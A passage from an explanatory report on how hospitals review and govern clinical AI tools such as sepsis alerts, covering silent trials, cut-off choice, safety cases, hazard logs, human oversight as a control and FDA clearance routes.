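An alert from this invented tool has only a 30% chance of being correct (40 out of 135). Its specificity is 90%, but the 10% error rate applies to the 950 patients without sepsis, who outnumber those with sepsis 19 to 1. The updated Epic model did worse at Michigan, where 13% of its alerts were correct.

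The committee should also ask how many of the 40 correct alerts came before staff had acted. If a quarter came too late, as at Oregon Health & Science University, only 30 could have helped, and staff would have to check 4.5 patients for each useful alert. Because 50 cases is a small sample, a tool that catches 40 of them could plausibly have a true sensitivity from 67% to 89%.

The table counts each patient once, but a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones would still be false. A committee that sees only patient-level results could badly underestimate how often alerts will interrupt staff.

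### Choosing a cut-off

The committee can choose a different cut-off from the one used in the trial. Because the hospital has stored every score, data scientists can work out what would have happened at other cut-offs. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Cut-off | Sepsis cases caught | False alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 of 50 | 38 | 44% |
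| Middle | 40 of 50 | 95 | 30% |
| Low | 45 of 50 | 190 | 19% |

Moving from the high to the middle cut-off catches ten more cases and adds 57 false alerts, or about six for each extra case. Moving from the middle to the low cut-off catches five more cases and adds 95 false alerts, or 19 for each extra case. A committee that would accept ten false alerts to catch one more case should therefore choose the middle cut-off, while one that would accept 20 should choose the low cut-off.

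Data scientists can calculate these rates, but they can't say how many false alerts are acceptable for each case caught. Doctors can help decide because they know what a missed case does to a patient, and nurses because they know how a false alert adds to the work of a busy shift. If the 1,000 patients arrive over ten days and each check takes ten minutes, staff would spend about two and a quarter hours a day on checks at the middle cut-off and nearly four at the low one. Patients can help too. HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, which describes the ethics review within FURM, says Stanford asks a standing panel of patients how to balance false positives against false negatives.

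One emergency department chose the cut-off for its sepsis alert after an earlier alert had failed because it produced too many false alarms and clinicians stopped engaging with it. According to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016), the team aimed for a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of about 7.2%. To avoid alert fatigue, it picked a cut-off that met the false positive target but caught only 76% of cases. Developers may also suggest a starting point. For the second version of its sepsis model, Epic recommended a cut-off of 25 for initial evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

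### Workflow and fairness

An accurate alert doesn't help a patient if nobody is free to respond. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* (2026), an expert consensus, advises emergency doctors to find the exact step at which a tool's output would appear, then judge whether staff could act on it given staffing levels, CT queues and the alerts they already receive.

Before deciding whether to adopt a tool, Stanford runs a simulation that combines the model's accuracy with the number of patients staff can handle. In the sepsis example, the middle cut-off produces 13.5 alerts a day. If nurses have time for only ten and can't tell which are most urgent, they will miss about a quarter of all alerts, including correct ones. The tool would then in effect catch 59% of sepsis cases instead of 80%. A committee should raise the cut-off or add staff, and should refuse the tool if neither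 is possible.

To check fairness, data scientists calculate the same figures for separate groups of patients. The results are hard to interpret when the groups are small. Suppose ten of the 50 patients with sepsis don't speak English, and the tool catches six of them (60%) but 34 of the other 40 (85%). That gap is worrying, but it could be due to chance. The committee could extend the silent trial until it has more cases, or launch with extra checks for those patients. Approving the tool because the gap is not statistically significant would be a mistake, since a trial this small could easily miss a real difference.

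Fairness also depends on who benefits. Stanford's reviewers examined a tool for finding peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. Its backers hoped it would reduce missed cases among patients who were not white or not male, but the reviewers found that most of the patients it would cover were white. The tool went ahead. Callahan and colleagues say that leaders tend to favour projects whose ethical problems staff can monitor or fix by changing the workflow.

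### Decision, conditions and launch

Advocate's committee can allow a high-risk tool under strict conditions, limit it to a pilot or research study, or refuse it if the risk is intolerable. For the sepsis alert, a pilot in one emergency department at the middle cut-off would be reasonable if nurses there can handle 13 or 14 alerts a day.

The conditions should include an override rule based on the silent trial's results. About 70% of alerts will be false, so an alert should prompt an examination, not treatment. The nurse could examine the patient within 15 minutes, then either call a doctor or dismiss the alert with a one-line reason. The rule should state that nurses don't need permission to dismiss an alert, to prevent misunderstandings like the one between Melissa Beebe and UC Davis. No one should withhold tests just because there was no alert, since ten of the 865 patients without one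 had sepsis.

Managers can also use the trial to judge overrides after launch. If 40 of every 135 alerts are correct, staff who dismiss 95 may be acting appropriately. If they dismiss 128, they must be rejecting at least 33 of the correct ones, and the hospital needs to find out why.

The committee could also authorize the clinical owner to stop the tool between meetings, and require its suspension if, for example, fewer than 20% of its alerts over a month prove correct. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) recommends that the approval also specify which patients the tool covers, which uses are prohibited, how staff report incidents and how the hospital handles updates. The committee should review the tool again after a new version or a workflow redesign, and review larger changes more thoroughly.

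At launch, Advocate gives users of a high-risk tool a label summarising the review, and it trains them regularly. The tool's owner must periodically confirm that staff still use it as approved and that it delivers the expected benefit. Stanford calls this stage a "loud" deployment, and may first introduce the tool to randomly chosen patients or wards to measure its effect on care.

Good test results don't guarantee approval. Stanford assessed a tool for detecting hospital-acquired sepsis. The tool would have affected about 2,700 patients a year. In the financial projections, missed cases cost so much compared with the benefits of correct alerts that the project would need outside funding. The ethics reviewers noted that nobody had tested the model in a clinical setting. Two of six proposals moved to implementation, and this tool was not one of them.

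### What each reviewer notices

Doctors can judge whether an alert adds to what they would already suspect and whether it leads to a useful treatment. Nurses know who will respond to the alert and what work that person will have to interrupt. Kim and colleagues' interviewees complained that the people evaluating AI were typically business administrators who didn't know enough about patient care. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (2026), written from a nursing perspective, warns that weak governance can increase clinicians' workload and harm patients.

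Data scientists are the most likely to notice that a model has learned from doctors' suspicions. IT staff know whether blood results reach the software in time for the score to be useful. Security staff ask where patients' data go and who can see them. Safety staff look for failures that an accuracy test would not reveal, such as a broken data feed that stops the alerts without anyone noticing. They may use hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the tool could cause harm. Lawyers check whether the software needs FDA clearance and whether the contract leaves the hospital to pay for the developer's mistakes.

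Ethicists often find risks to people the tool was not designed for. At Stanford, they asked whether a tool that selects emergency patients for electrocardiograms could make other patients wait longer for theirs. They warned that software for improving hospital records could raise patients' bills. They also found that a model meant to prevent emergency visits by cancer patients was trained on data from people who came to the emergency department, so it might direct help away from those who seldom seek care.

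Patients can say what they would want to know about a tool and which errors worry them most, but many hospitals struggle to include them. For *AI Governance in Health Systems*, Parker, Economou and Silcox worked with six American health systems and interviewed others. Hospitals told them that letting people who are not employees see the full review raised legal and practical problems. Some use ethicists instead or consult existing patient committees. An ethicist can describe what patients have said about other tools, but that is a poor replacement for asking patients about the tool under review. Stanford interviews eight to ten people about each tool, including patients, and its patient panel also reviews the draft ethics report.

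### Who has the final word

Parker and colleagues found that health systems differ in who makes the final decision. In some, the person paying for the tool decides. In others, the review team or a larger committee decides, or executives do after receiving the committee's advice. Some governance groups can veto a tool, while others can only make recommendations.

The difference matters most when reviewers object to a tool that managers want. Parker and colleagues describe how a group might recommend against a tool because of specific risks, but decision-makers might still declare it a high priority. The group could then have to help reduce those risks. This may make the tool safer, but it also means reviewers can't stop a tool whose risks they think nobody can fix.

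Committees can settle disagreements among members by a vote, by the chair's decision or by giving each specialist a veto. In a vote, a majority who like the tool can outvote the one person who has seen the problem. A chair can decide quickly but may favour a colleague's project. If every specialist has a veto, the committee may approve very little. Advocate's risk rating is a compromise in which one high-risk answer sends a tool to the committee but is not enough to reject it. Separate cybersecurity and financial reviews can still block a tool afterwards, so those departments have something close to a veto whatever the committee's rules.

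A sensible rule for clinical safety would let any committee member pause a decision by naming a specific harm and the evidence that would resolve the concern. The committee could vote once it had that evidence. For example, a nurse who thought the sepsis alert would overwhelm the night shift could ask for hourly alert counts, which the silent trial has already recorded.

### Mayo, Duke, Stanford and Wisconsin compared

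Mayo Clinic set up its Software as a Medical Device Review Board in 2022, mainly for tools its own staff develop. The board judges whether a tool counts as a medical device under FDA rules and recommends ways to control its risks (Loufek, Vidal and colleagues, 2024, *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions for Safe, Effective, and Ethical*). Most of the voting members are practising physicians. They often reach consensus by comparing a tool with earlier cases.

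Duke Health's *AI Evaluation & Governance (E&G) Program* describes a joint committee of the medical school and health system that keeps a registry and evaluates tools from development or purchase onwards. Its leaders include specialists in data science and healthcare quality, along with the chairs of its regulatory, evaluation and implementation groups, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. The process includes checkpoints at which a tool can be stopped, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026). *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (2026) lists a silent evaluation as one of the four phases of the process.

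| | Structure | Powers | Reported caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | One central board, mostly physicians | Recommends controls; other bodies use its advice | More than 300 requests and 150 reviews, about 15% of them full reviews |
| Duke Health | Oversight committee with specialist groups | Checkpoints that can stop a tool | 52 models under oversight when Duke published its framework |
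| Stanford Health Care | Assessment team reports to an executive committee | Executive committee decides which tools advance | Six first-stage assessments, two tools advanced |
| UW Health | Central committee with a sub-committee for each tool | Approves tools and oversees them after launch | Ten deployments, two retirements and one tool rejected before launch, across nine applications |

Mayo's figures are approximate, because Loufek and colleagues' article prints them with question marks. The caseloads also measure different things, so they can't show which system is strictest. UW Health's ten deployments and one rejection could mean that reviewers are lenient or that staff bring them only promising tools.

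The committees differ in their power. Mayo's board advises, so it does not vet tools on its own, although other Mayo bodies may act on its advice. At Stanford, one group assesses a tool and executives decide whether to use it, which protects the assessment from budget pressure but leaves the executives free to disagree with it. Stanford's chief medical information officer said in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) that the executives attend the committees themselves instead of sending delegates. UW Health's sub-committees keep meeting after launch, so the people who tested a sepsis alert are still responsible for it when its performance changes.

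All of these systems depend on someone telling the reviewers that a tool exists. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that UW Health's committee may not know about AI that a vendor has built into a larger product without marketing it as an algorithm. Parker and colleagues report the same problem when an update adds AI to software a hospital already uses. Purchasing and IT departments can catch some of these cases.

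### Objections to local review

Review delays the use of tools that could help patients, such as a good sepsis alert. Stanford's team aimed to finish one assessment stage a month while working on two at a time, so each stage would take about two months on average. A tool that went through all three stages in sequence would take about six months. Senior leaders and developers at Advocate worried that a slow, bureaucratic process would leave the health system behind its competitors.

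Hospitals can avoid much of the delay by sorting tools by risk. Mayo's experts can clear a simple tool in a 30-minute review once the tool's team has spent a few hours gathering evidence, while a full review takes about two weeks. Stanford ran only an ethics review before piloting GPT-4 for drafting replies to patients. These shortcuts save little time on a sepsis alert, because its silent trial has to last until enough patients have developed sepsis. The hospital can still save time by starting the trial while lawyers negotiate the contract, or by running it at several sites at once.

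Cost is hard to avoid. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single model into a workflow, and the review also needs skilled staff. *Paying for clinical AI* (2026) describes a health system that offered an AI note-taking tool to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user, but needed a ten-person team to support it.

A review can pay for itself by preventing a bad purchase. Stanford declined to advance a tool for detecting a type of heart attack because it would have affected only about 150 patients a year, too few to justify the expense. But refusing tools for this reason puts patients with rare conditions at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues' interviewees also noticed that well-funded departments such as radiology and cardiology could get their problems addressed before those of paediatrics or women's health. A committee should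 record when it refuses a tool because of cost, so that nobody later assumes the tool was found unsafe.

A tool's supporters can also dominate the review process. Interviewees told Kim and colleagues that a clinical leader with links to a vendor could start a purchase without thorough central review. Even a formal process gives supporters considerable influence. At Advocate, the tool's owner supplies much of the evidence and helps decide the risk rating. Stanford's ethics team coaches proposers to make the strongest possible case.

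Some hospitals created organisation-wide committees to prevent such purchases. An independent test also makes it harder for a supporter to exaggerate a tool's accuracy. Owners should still take part because they understand the clinical problem best, but they should declare any ties to the vendor, answer questions and then leave the decision to others. Stanford's ethics team sends its report directly to the decision-makers, and HEAL-AI says that it sometimes helps the organisation "say no".

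Small hospitals may be unable to do most of this. Parker and colleagues found governance teams of one to three people. Some relied on the developer's figures and checked local performance only through informal pilots or after launch. A silent trial also takes longer in a small hospital. One with a tenth as many patients as the hospital in the example would need 100 days instead of ten to see 50 sepsis cases.

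Wells and colleagues suggest regional partnerships for reviewing high-risk tools, and Parker and colleagues want experienced health systems to share their forms and procedures. Outside organisations can also test some tools, and accreditation may eventually set a common minimum standard. A partner can judge the developer's evidence, examine the contract and explain how the tool fails, but it can't tell a small hospital the right cut-off for a sepsis alert, because that depends on the hospital's own patients and on how many alerts its nurses can answer. If the hospital can't run even a basic silent trial, it should wait for a partner who can help it run one.

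## What can medicine's safety methods add to the review?

A silent trial measures how often a sepsis alert is wrong, but a committee also has to work out how each error could harm a patient and what would prevent that harm. Hospitals already have methods for this, some borrowed from aerospace and car-making. These methods require reviewers to name each danger and the control meant to contain it, which tends to expose untested controls. For clinical AI, the most doubtful control is often the clinician who is expected to catch the tool's mistakes.

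### Scoring what could go wrong

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) has been used in healthcare since the early 1990s. A team from several professions makes a flowchart of a process and lists the ways each step could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detectability, where a high detectability score means that staff would probably not notice the failure in time. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and starts with the failures that have the highest numbers.

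A sepsis alert can fail by not going off for a patient who has sepsis. The team might score this failure 9 for severity, because untreated sepsis can kill, 4 for likelihood, and 7 for detectability, because nothing appears on the screen. The risk priority number is 9 × 4 × 7 = 252. If the hospital then has nurses check vital signs at set times in patients without an alert, and the team decides that this lowers the detectability score to 3, the number falls to 108.

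Multiplying the scores is hard to justify. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the scales are ordinal, which means they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A score of 4 is worse than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The hospital teams they studied gave a likelihood score of 5 to a failure expected every six months, 8 to a monthly one and 9 to one expected every three or four days. A failure scored 8 is therefore six times as frequent as one scored 5, and a failure scored 9 is about eight times as frequent as one scored 8. But moving from 5 to 8 raises the risk priority number by 60%, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it by only 12.5%.

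Very different failures can also have the same number. A needless blood test after a false alarm might score 4 for severity, 9 for likelihood and 7 for detectability, which also multiply to 252. If the team then rated both failures one point more severe, the missed case of sepsis would gain 28 points and the blood test 63.

The fall from 252 to 108, a 57% cut in the risk score, reflects only the team's opinion of the nurses' check. The silent trial provides better evidence. In the invented trial of 1,000 patients over ten days, the tool missed ten of the 50 patients with sepsis, or one a day. On the scale those hospital teams used, that is a likelihood of at least 9, so the missed alert would score at least 567 without the check and at least 243 with it. The committee needs to know how many of the ten missed patients the nurses would find and how much time the check would take. About 86 patients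 a day would have no alert, so spending two minutes on each would take nearly three hours of nursing time a day.

Teams can overlook important failures as well. Shebl and colleagues compared two teams' analyses of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports from the same English NHS trust. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. The numbers are small, and staff report only some errors. But a missed alert is also an omission, so a team reviewing AI could easily overlook it too.

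Hospitals don't agree on what counts as a high score either. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies from children's hospital care, lists thresholds of 65, 150 and 212.5, although their scales differ. A score of 108 could therefore require action in one hospital and none in another. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* still recommends the multiplied score as an "objective comparison across risks".

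The flowchart and the list of failures are still useful. Shebl and colleagues found that the teams' flowcharts matched what a researcher saw on the wards. A committee can keep the three scores separate and require a control for any failure that could kill a patient, even if the team expects it to be rare.

### The safety case and the hazard log

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It begins with a claim, for example that the sepsis alert is acceptably safe for adults in one emergency department at the middle cut-off. The argument divides this into smaller claims: the model catches enough cases, nurses can handle 13 or 14 alerts a day, and somebody will notice if the alerts stop. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can find the weak point without judging the whole tool at once.

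A hazard log accompanies the safety case. It lists the ways a system could harm patients, the controls on each, and the risk that remains, and it is kept up to date. Part of a log for the sepsis alert might look like this.

| Hazard | Control | Evidence needed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with sepsis gets no alert | Nurses check patients without alerts at set times | How many of the trial's missed cases the check finds | Patients whom both the tool and the nurse miss |
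| An alert leads staff to give fluids to a patient who cannot clear them | The alert prompts an examination, and the order screen shows dialysis status | Practice runs with simulated dialysis patients | Patients whose dialysis is not yet on record |
| The data feed breaks and alerts stop | IT staff get a warning after eight hours without an alert | A planned disconnection before launch | Patients who arrive before the warning |

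The eight hours in the last row come from the silent trial. If alerts arrived independently at a steady rate of 13.5 a day, about one eight-hour shift in 90 would pass without an alert by chance. IT staff would get a false warning roughly once a month, which seems acceptable if it lets them find a broken feed the same day.

England has two national safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organisations that use the software. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, who signs off the safety case. The manufacturer's hazard log differs from the hospital's because the two organisations know different things. For example, a manufacturer knows that its sepsis model needs a blood count to work reliably in the first hour, and a hospital knows how long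 its laboratory takes at night. According to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, a manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971, the international risk standard for medical devices, must still meet the NHS requirements.

People interpret the "existing controls" column in NHS England's hazard log template in many different ways, according to the consultancy Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025). A team that counts nurses' ordinary vigilance as an existing control will start with a lower risk rating and may never check whether that vigilance works.

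The DCB0129 and DCB0160 standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that AI needs forms of governance that the standards do not adequately provide. All 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers wanted to keep the requirements mandatory and called for stronger checks on compliance. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England has said it will publish a summary of the responses and its plans for revision. Until it replaces the 2018 versions, health bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" them. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 will allow future versions to be binding, including on software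 suppliers.

A clinical safety officer's sign-off protects patients only if hospitals cannot launch software without it, and many NHS organisations have not completed safety assurance for the tools they use. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in 2025, and 178 supplied data on 14,747 uses of digital technology. About 70% of these uses had no documented safety assurance, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, and the median organisation had fully assured only a quarter of its technologies. The figures cover all digital tools, not just AI, and missing paperwork does not prove that a tool is dangerous.

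### A safety argument for an AI that recommends sepsis treatment

The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for assembling evidence about machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues designed it to run alongside development instead of after it (*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, 2021). Its six stages cover the scope of the safety argument, the safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. A team that completes them all produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied the method to an emergency braking system for cars.

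For a sepsis alert, the developer would start from the hazard of a missed patient and turn it into a requirement, such as catching 80% of cases in every age group before staff have ordered a blood culture. That requirement would mean leaving blood culture orders out of the model's inputs at the data stage, because otherwise the model could score well by repeating what doctors already suspected.

The best-known medical example concerns treatment. The AI Clinician, a research system developed at Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. It was trained on past patients' records by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which actions lead to the highest reward, here survival at 90 days. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision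 support systems*, used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often clinicians had made them.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the large veins | No fluid | 53.8% |
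| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% |

The team then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original AI recommended 20,079, and the retrained version recommended 18,929. The last figure is 12% lower than the clinicians', but the rate fell only from 2.2% to 1.9% of all decisions. The penalty discourages hazardous decisions without forbidding them, so most remained.

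The study shows that developers can turn clinical dangers into requirements, test a model against them and improve it. Retraining lowered the model's estimated value, a measure based on expected rewards, from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Some of that fall was inevitable because the new reward included penalties.

No one yet knows whether the retrained model would be safer for patients. Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after "safe" and "unsafe" decisions, and some of the decisions they counted as unsafe may have been good care. The patients whose low blood pressure clinicians left untreated tended to be less ill otherwise. The records may also include dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. The four scenarios omit many other dangers, such as giving fluids to someone with heart failure, and none covers a dialysis patient like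 Adam Hart's.

Festor and colleagues also left out testing on the ward, and call their approach "necessary but not sufficient". *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that even a complete argument about the model would leave a gap, because methods like AMLAS do not fully address how clinicians and AI interact. A model can meet every requirement and still harm a patient if the nurse misreads its output or never sees it. A hospital's safety case therefore needs separate evidence about how staff use the tool.

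### Authority to stop the line

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, authorizes all its staff to stop unsafe care. Its executives visited Toyota in Japan in 2002 and saw assembly workers halt a production line when they found a defect. The hospital then created Patient Safety Alerts, which any employee can raise by phone or online. Staff must also immediately halt any activity that could cause a patient further harm, according to Relias Media's *Alert system helps stop error before it harms*. Some feared the hospital would "never get the line started again". The chief executive insisted on the plan and had executives, not supervisors, answer the calls, as Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* recounts.

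A 2005 case tested the rule. A nurse asked a doctor to stop a procedure because he was not following the protocol, but he refused. She raised an alert, and the leader who answered it ordered him to stop. He then berated her for reporting him, so she raised a second alert, and the hospital took him off duty while it investigated. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* credits the case with persuading other staff that the hospital would support them.

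The same article reports that staff had raised 50,000 alerts by September 2014 and that liability claims fell 74% between 2005 and 2015. These are the organisation's own figures, with no comparison hospital, and Virginia Mason made many other changes in those years. The alerts also include minor problems such as loose tape on a stair, so the total is a poor measure of how often anyone stopped treatment. In 2013, 80% of staff who answered a survey said they could speak up freely about risks to patients.

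Applied to AI, the rule would let any staff member halt an action a tool had triggered for one patient and call someone with stop authority. Hart could have called an executive when the charge nurse insisted on fluids, instead of relying on a doctor who happened to overhear. Melissa Beebe would have had a rule protecting her from discipline.

Suspending the tool for a whole ward is more complicated. Stopping a production line prevents it from making more faulty cars, but patients can still have sepsis when the hospital switches off its alert. In the invented trial, 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis would lose their alert. The hospital therefore needs a substitute, such as scheduled checks by nurses, before it lets anyone suspend the tool.

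Suspending the tool also requires sensible grounds. The tool produces nine or ten false alarms a day, so one false alarm can't justify suspension. Good reasons could include alerts attached to the wrong patient, a whole day without alerts, or the same complaint from several wards. Most staff would see only one of these signs, so whoever answers the calls has to compare them. That person must also be able to turn the tool off. Dennstädt and colleagues say that those who oversee a high-risk system need both the authority and the technical means to deactivate it. At night, the technical means may depend on whether anyone from IT is on call.

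### Committees that already vet drugs, trials and doctors

A pharmacy and therapeutics committee chooses which approved drugs a hospital will stock, and may restrict some to certain patients or specialists. An AI governance committee does much the same when it decides where staff may use a product that a regulator has cleared. Both can also act on reports of harm.

A drug approved in March has the same ingredients in June, but a sepsis model may have a new version by then. Even an unchanged model can behave differently if the laboratory changes how it reports results. Drugs have also usually been through randomised trials before they reach the committee. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) note in *'Team-in-the-loop'* that researchers had proposed similar trials and audits for AI but that nobody had made them mandatory.

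Research ethics boards protect people who take part in studies, so they are a good model for the pilot stage, when nobody yet knows whether a tool will help. They are a weaker model for routine use. A study has a protocol, an end date and usually participants who can decline, while a sepsis alert scores every patient indefinitely. An ethics board may also approve a study of a tool that turns out not to work, because the study is meant to find that out.

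The safety monitoring board of a clinical trial is a closer parallel to stop authority. The board reviews results from all the patients as they accumulate and recommends stopping the trial if too many are being harmed, using rules that the researchers wrote beforehand.

However, the board relies on a comparison group. Once every ward has the sepsis alert, a rise in deaths could come from the tool or from a bad flu season. A hospital can keep a comparison for a while by introducing the tool to randomly chosen wards first, as Stanford sometimes does. A trial's monitoring board also disbands when the trial ends, but an AI tool needs monitoring for as long as the hospital uses it.

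Hospitals check a doctor's qualifications and decide which procedures the doctor may perform. This process, called credentialing, suggests a way to introduce AI in stages. Morgan and colleagues describe how newly qualified British doctors work under observation while supervisors record feedback. An AI tool could similarly move from a silent trial to a supervised pilot and then to wider use. Its permission could cover only specific tasks and lapse when the software changes.

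A good record is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor. A doctor who handles hard cases well can usually handle easy ones, but a model may fail on a simple case that differs from its training data. Senior doctors can also question a trainee about a decision and hear where the trainee is unsure. A model's written explanation is a poor substitute because explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice.

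A doctor's bad habit mostly affects that doctor's own patients, but a faulty model can repeat its error wherever it runs. If an update caused a model as widely used as Epic's to miss patients on dialysis, it could miss them in hundreds of hospitals on the same night. This risk strengthens the case for a national clearinghouse for reports of harm.

### When does "the clinician will catch it" count as a control?

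Safety engineers rank controls by how little they depend on people behaving consistently. WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *Hierarchy of controls* (2026) lists removing a hazard first, then replacing it, isolating people from it, changing how they work and giving them protective equipment. A clinician's check belongs in the fourth group, changes to how people work.

One danger is that a sepsis alert leads staff to give fluids to a dialysis patient. The hospital could remove the link between the alert and the fluid order. It could also have the software block the order for anyone on dialysis until a doctor clears it, although this hard stop could delay treatment for a patient who needs fluid. Telling nurses to be careful is the weakest option. A committee should look for stronger controls first and rely on clinicians only for the risk that remains.

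A human check can look more reliable in a log than it is, especially when several people share the check. Virginia Mason Institute's *A Doctor's Courage* describes a handwritten prescription that about half the doctors at a meeting read as 25 milligrams and the rest as 75. A ward clerk, a pharmacist and a nurse had each handled it, and none had stopped it. The same unclear handwriting or trust in a colleague can defeat every check at once, so a log should not include a combined miss rate calculated as if the checks were independent. On that assumption, three people who each caught 80% of errors would together miss fewer than one in 100.

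Clinicians may also fail to notice when a tool stops working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in stages from 90% to zero. The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Only six reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. The AI's accuracy fell faster than it would in most real faults, and the participants could not examine a patient, so the result may not apply directly to a ward.

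Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the clinician and AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the clinician alone. The second standard is more useful for a hazard log, because a clinician who does worse with a broken tool than with no tool is not controlling the hazard.

"The clinician will catch it" should count as a safeguard only if the log records who checks and what information that person has that the AI does not use. A nurse who examines a flagged patient has such information, but a doctor who reads an AI summary without opening the record does not. The clinician must also have the time and authority to act. If the AI fails to raise an alert, something else has to prompt the check.

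The hospital then needs to measure how often the check works. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* gives each failure a required control and a minimum standard it must meet before use, and a hazard log could do the same. If nurses found six of the ten patients the sepsis tool missed, their true success rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, a range too wide to support a claim of safety.

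Planted errors can provide more cases without putting patients at risk. The University of York's *Healthcare SAM project* recommends simulations away from patients and dry runs in the place of care to find out whether staff can follow the procedure. If nurses caught all ten planted errors, the hospital could be 95% confident only that they catch at least 74% of errors like those. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the nurses would have to catch all of 59 planted errors. The tests should include night shifts, and staff should not know which cases contain errors.

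A good test result can mislead if conditions on the ward are different. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a note-taking tool with a safeguard against users who try to manipulate it. The safeguard greatly reduced out-of-scope output in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the tool. The MHRA also warns against treating human oversight as a "fixed" control, because checks can weaken as staff come to trust a tool. Its workshops considered review time and the extent of edits as possible signs of how carefully users check the tool's output.

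For the sepsis alert, the hospital could record how long nurses take to dismiss an alert after opening it, and review a sample of the dismissals. *From Algorithm to Bedside* also recommends tracking the number of alerts and the time to action. If nurses who used to spend several minutes examining a patient begin to dismiss alerts within seconds, the safety officer should stop counting their check as a control and raise the risk rating in the log.

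## Which outside bodies approve clinical AI, and what do they check?

Government regulators and the private firms they authorise can keep a clinical AI tool off the market, but usually only if it counts as a medical device. Private accreditors review hospitals and developers that apply, and a tool can reach patients without their approval. None of these bodies routinely tests whether a particular hospital's nurses and doctors catch the tool's mistakes. Yet American law exempts some software from review partly because a clinician can check its advice.

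| Body | What it reviews | Can it keep a tool off the market? | What it requires on override |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (US) | Software that counts as a medical device | Yes | No general rule; it depends on the use the maker describes |
| Notified bodies (EU) | Medical devices above the lowest risk class | Yes, by refusing a certificate | From August 2028, features that let people override and stop high-risk AI |
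| MHRA and approved bodies (UK) | Medical devices, though makers certify the lowest class themselves | Yes | No general rule for AI devices |
| Joint Commission (US) | Hospitals and other care organisations | No | Left to the hospital's own policies |
| URAC (US) | Developers and users of AI that apply | No | Left largely to the applicant's own policies |

### The FDA's routes to market

In the United States, a company that makes a software device of moderate or high risk usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Most AI devices get this permission through the 510(k) route, by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. If no such device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request, and later products can use its device as their comparison. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence, usually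 from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective.

The FDA can refuse a product on any of these routes. But for 510(k) clearance, it compares the product with an earlier one, and companies often support their applications with accuracy tests on stored scans or records. A hospital can't infer from the clearance that patients do better when staff use the tool.

Clearance also covers only the use the company describes. Suppose a company says a radiologist will read every chest X-ray alongside its AI. A hospital that later lets the AI set aside "normal" X-rays unread has removed the check the FDA took into account. No general rule requires an AI device to have an override, so the hospital must compare its planned workflow with the one in the clearance. It must also choose the cut-off and decide who responds to an alert.

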